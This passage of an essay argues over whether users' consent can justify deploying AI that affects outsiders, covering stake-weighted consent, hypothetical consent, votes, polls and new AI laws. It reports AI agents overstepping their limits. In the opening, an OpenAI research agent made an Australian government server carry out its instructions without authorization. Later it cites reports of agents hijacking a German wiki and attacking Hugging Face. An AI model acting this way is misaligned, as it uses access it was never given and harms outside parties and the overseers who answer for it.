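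No customer had asked for this research, so no user's acceptance could cover it. A customer's request would not have justified it either, because only the Australian authorities could let an agent into the government server. They had invited the public to look up statistics through its interface, but they had not permitted anyone to use that interface to make the server carry out an agent's instructions, as happened here.

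The damage seems to have been small, and it came from an internal research run, not a product launch. But customers' agents also act on other people's websites, and OpenAI's agents affected other outsiders besides Medicare in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of them had hijacked a German wiki and that another group had launched cyberattacks against the AI company Hugging Face. No number of ChatGPT users could give OpenAI permission on behalf of the wiki's owners.

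Some people supply a system's data without being its users. *Can AI be Consentful?* describes how Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs it collected from social media and other sites without telling the people in them. Police forces willingly used the service, but their acceptance is no evidence that the people in the photographs accepted it. Most of those people couldn't object because they didn't know Clearview had their photographs.

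A count of users can therefore give a misleading picture of how far the affected people have agreed. Farzulla proposes weighting each person's consent by her stake in the decision. The rule is that a decision has authorization if

(stake of those who consent) ÷ (stake of everyone affected) ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a system has 900 users with a stake of 1 each, and its data center has 100 neighbors with a stake of 12 each. If all the users consent and none of the neighbors do, 90% of the affected people have agreed. But they hold only 900 of the 2,100 units of stake, or about 43%, so the decision would fail even at a threshold of one half.

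The result depends heavily on these numbers, which are invented. Farzulla accepts that anyone who applies the rule must defend the size of the stakes and their choice of who counts as affected. A company could get the result it wanted by assigning outsiders a stake of zero.

### The problem of the veto

Farzulla's principle in its full form sets θ at 1, so everyone affected must consent and hardly anything would pass. Suppose each affected person is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that all agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000. A single holdout could block a useful medical system or demand a large payment to agree. Locke, who saw the same difficulty, required everyone's consent only to form a political community. He thought the majority had to decide after that because the community could not otherwise act.

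One objection is that if AI companies need consent from everyone they affect, so does nearly every business. Ordinary technologies also spread without universal consent. Nobody asked every pedestrian to accept cars, for example. Similarly, a new bakery may ruin an old one without its owner's permission.

This is a good objection to demanding universal consent, but it doesn't show that users' acceptance can justify deployment. The old baker had no right to keep his customers, so the new one didn't need permission to attract them. A pedestrian does have a right not to be run over. We still let people drive, but drivers' acceptance of cars doesn't make this fair to her. Legislatures protect her by licensing drivers, setting safety standards and usually requiring insurance, and she can sue a careless driver who injures her. So an AI company that compares its product to cars should expect similar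 rules.

### Other grounds for deployment

A company could argue that everyone would have agreed to the deployment if they had been well informed and considered it fairly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Even if he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew its value, he argued, nobody may force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

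Hypothetical consent is more useful for designing rules. If people who didn't know whether they would be users or bystanders would insist on certain safety tests, that is a reason to think the tests are fair, even if no one has actually agreed to them. Levinson and Pozen note that lawmakers can write mandatory rules by copying the terms that people would have accepted under ideal conditions. The method is riskier when a company uses it to judge its own product, because the company may imagine people who are easy to please.

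Great need can sometimes justify acting without consent. Christopher Heath Wellman used this idea to defend the state in *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy* (1996), arguing that a person may take someone's car without permission if this is the only way to get a third person to the hospital in time. A company whose AI might help cure diseases could make a similar argument. But the benefit would have to be vital and unavailable by other means, and the burden on people who never agreed would have to be reasonable. Releasing a chatbot three months before a competitor does would rarely meet these conditions.

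Democratic authorization has the advantage that real people give it and no single person can veto it. A legislature can hear from people who don't use AI, and it can attach conditions. But its authority has limits. Australians had no vote in the country where OpenAI is based, and a majority may be too willing to put a minority at risk, which is why democracies protect some rights against majorities.

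A legislature also has to act before anyone can claim its approval. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models) by December 4, 2026, but none had become law. Releasing a model in the meantime may be lawful, but treating Congress's inaction as approval is the same mistake as treating silence as consent.

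Fair rules with redress might also justify deployment. On this view, a company may impose limited risks on people who haven't agreed if it follows public safety rules and compensates anyone it harms. Compensation suits harms that money can repair, such as the cost of securing a server after a break-in. It works badly when the victim doesn't know about the harm, as when the Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach for almost three months. It also can't make up for deaths, or for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay, so those risks call for rules that prevent the harm.

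Rules that a legislature has approved, together with a right to compensation, seem the most promising basis for deploying AI around people who never chose it. We justify cars in roughly the same way, but this approach does not solve the problem of harm across borders.

### What people have said when asked

On November 3, 2026, some Americans voted directly on data centers, one part of AI's expansion. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

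These votes carry authority over what gets built in those towns, and people who never use AI could take part in them. They are weaker evidence of whether people accept AI itself, since someone can vote against a data center because of her electricity bill and still use a chatbot. The towns also may not represent the country, because people are more likely to organize a ballot measure where opposition is already strong. By voting yes, Harwood's voters can permit a data center in Harwood, but they can't authorize what an AI system running there does to people in Canberra.

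Pollsters can ask people about AI directly. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted developers either to prove superhuman AI safe and controllable before building it or never to build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

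A campaign group may choose wording that favors its cause, but Gallup's result supports the same conclusion. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI means approving of how companies develop it. A person can use a chatbot every day and still want strict rules for the next one, much as a driver can want stricter limits on exhaust fumes.

Poll answers still don't authorize or forbid anything. The respondents gave an opinion, probably after little thought, and nobody told them it would bind anyone. They may also have pictured something different from what companies are building. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports surveys in which 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. If the staff are right, even a large majority in favor of "advanced AI" might be approving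 something much less powerful than what they would get.

### Four responses to failing consent

Levinson and Pozen sort lawmakers' responses to failing consent into four strategies. Recent laws that apply to AI include examples of each.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lowers the standard for consent to the use of personal data in scientific research, including commercial research. A person can consent to a whole area of research if the researchers can't yet fully identify their purposes. The researchers must follow recognized ethical standards and, where they can, let her agree to only part of the research. An AI company could use this rule if its work counts as scientific research.

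Levinson and Pozen call this strategy "defining consent down". They acknowledge that imperfect consent can still reflect some of what people want, and that better consent may be too burdensome to obtain. But broad consent does not cover people the researchers never asked.

Mandatory rules are an alternative to relying on users' consent. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Users can't waive these audits by clicking "I agree", and the audits may also protect people who have never used the developer's products.

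Australia plans something similar in response to the Medicare breach. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), a new regulator would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior" to the government, and they could face financial penalties.

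Levinson and Pozen argue that the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent mainly serves some other goal and keeps failing to achieve it. The case for mandatory rules is even clearer when they protect outsiders, because users' consent was never a way to protect them. Mandatory rules do remove some choice, since a user who would accept a cheaper, unaudited model may not be able to get one.

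Lawmakers can strengthen the protections around consent, as Illinois did for therapy in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with the notes must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get her consent. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI alongside unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, nor does closing a pop-up. These rules address much of the problem with unread terms. But the Act also bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, even if the client agrees.

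A client who can't find another therapist may still sign the new form for the same reason she would have signed the old one.

Levinson and Pozen consider changing the background conditions the best solution, although they expect many people to dismiss it as utopian. This means reducing the power of dominant companies or helping weaker parties bargain together, so that people can realistically refuse. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, takes a modest step in this direction by calling for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature provides the money. Researchers and small companies that could use the cluster would depend less on a few large providers, so their acceptance of those providers' terms would be more of a free choice.

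Collective bargaining can change conditions more directly. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. *Can AI be Consentful?* finds it unclear how well these agreements will protect actors. Bargaining as a group also restricts individuals. The union's terms may prevent an actor from accepting less money for wider use of her voice, even if she wants to. Levinson and Pozen call this a "consent–consent tradeoff" and think reformers must be open to it.

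A union, however, bargains only for its members. People whom a cloned voice might deceive over the phone need rules against the deception that apply regardless of what the actor and the company have agreed.
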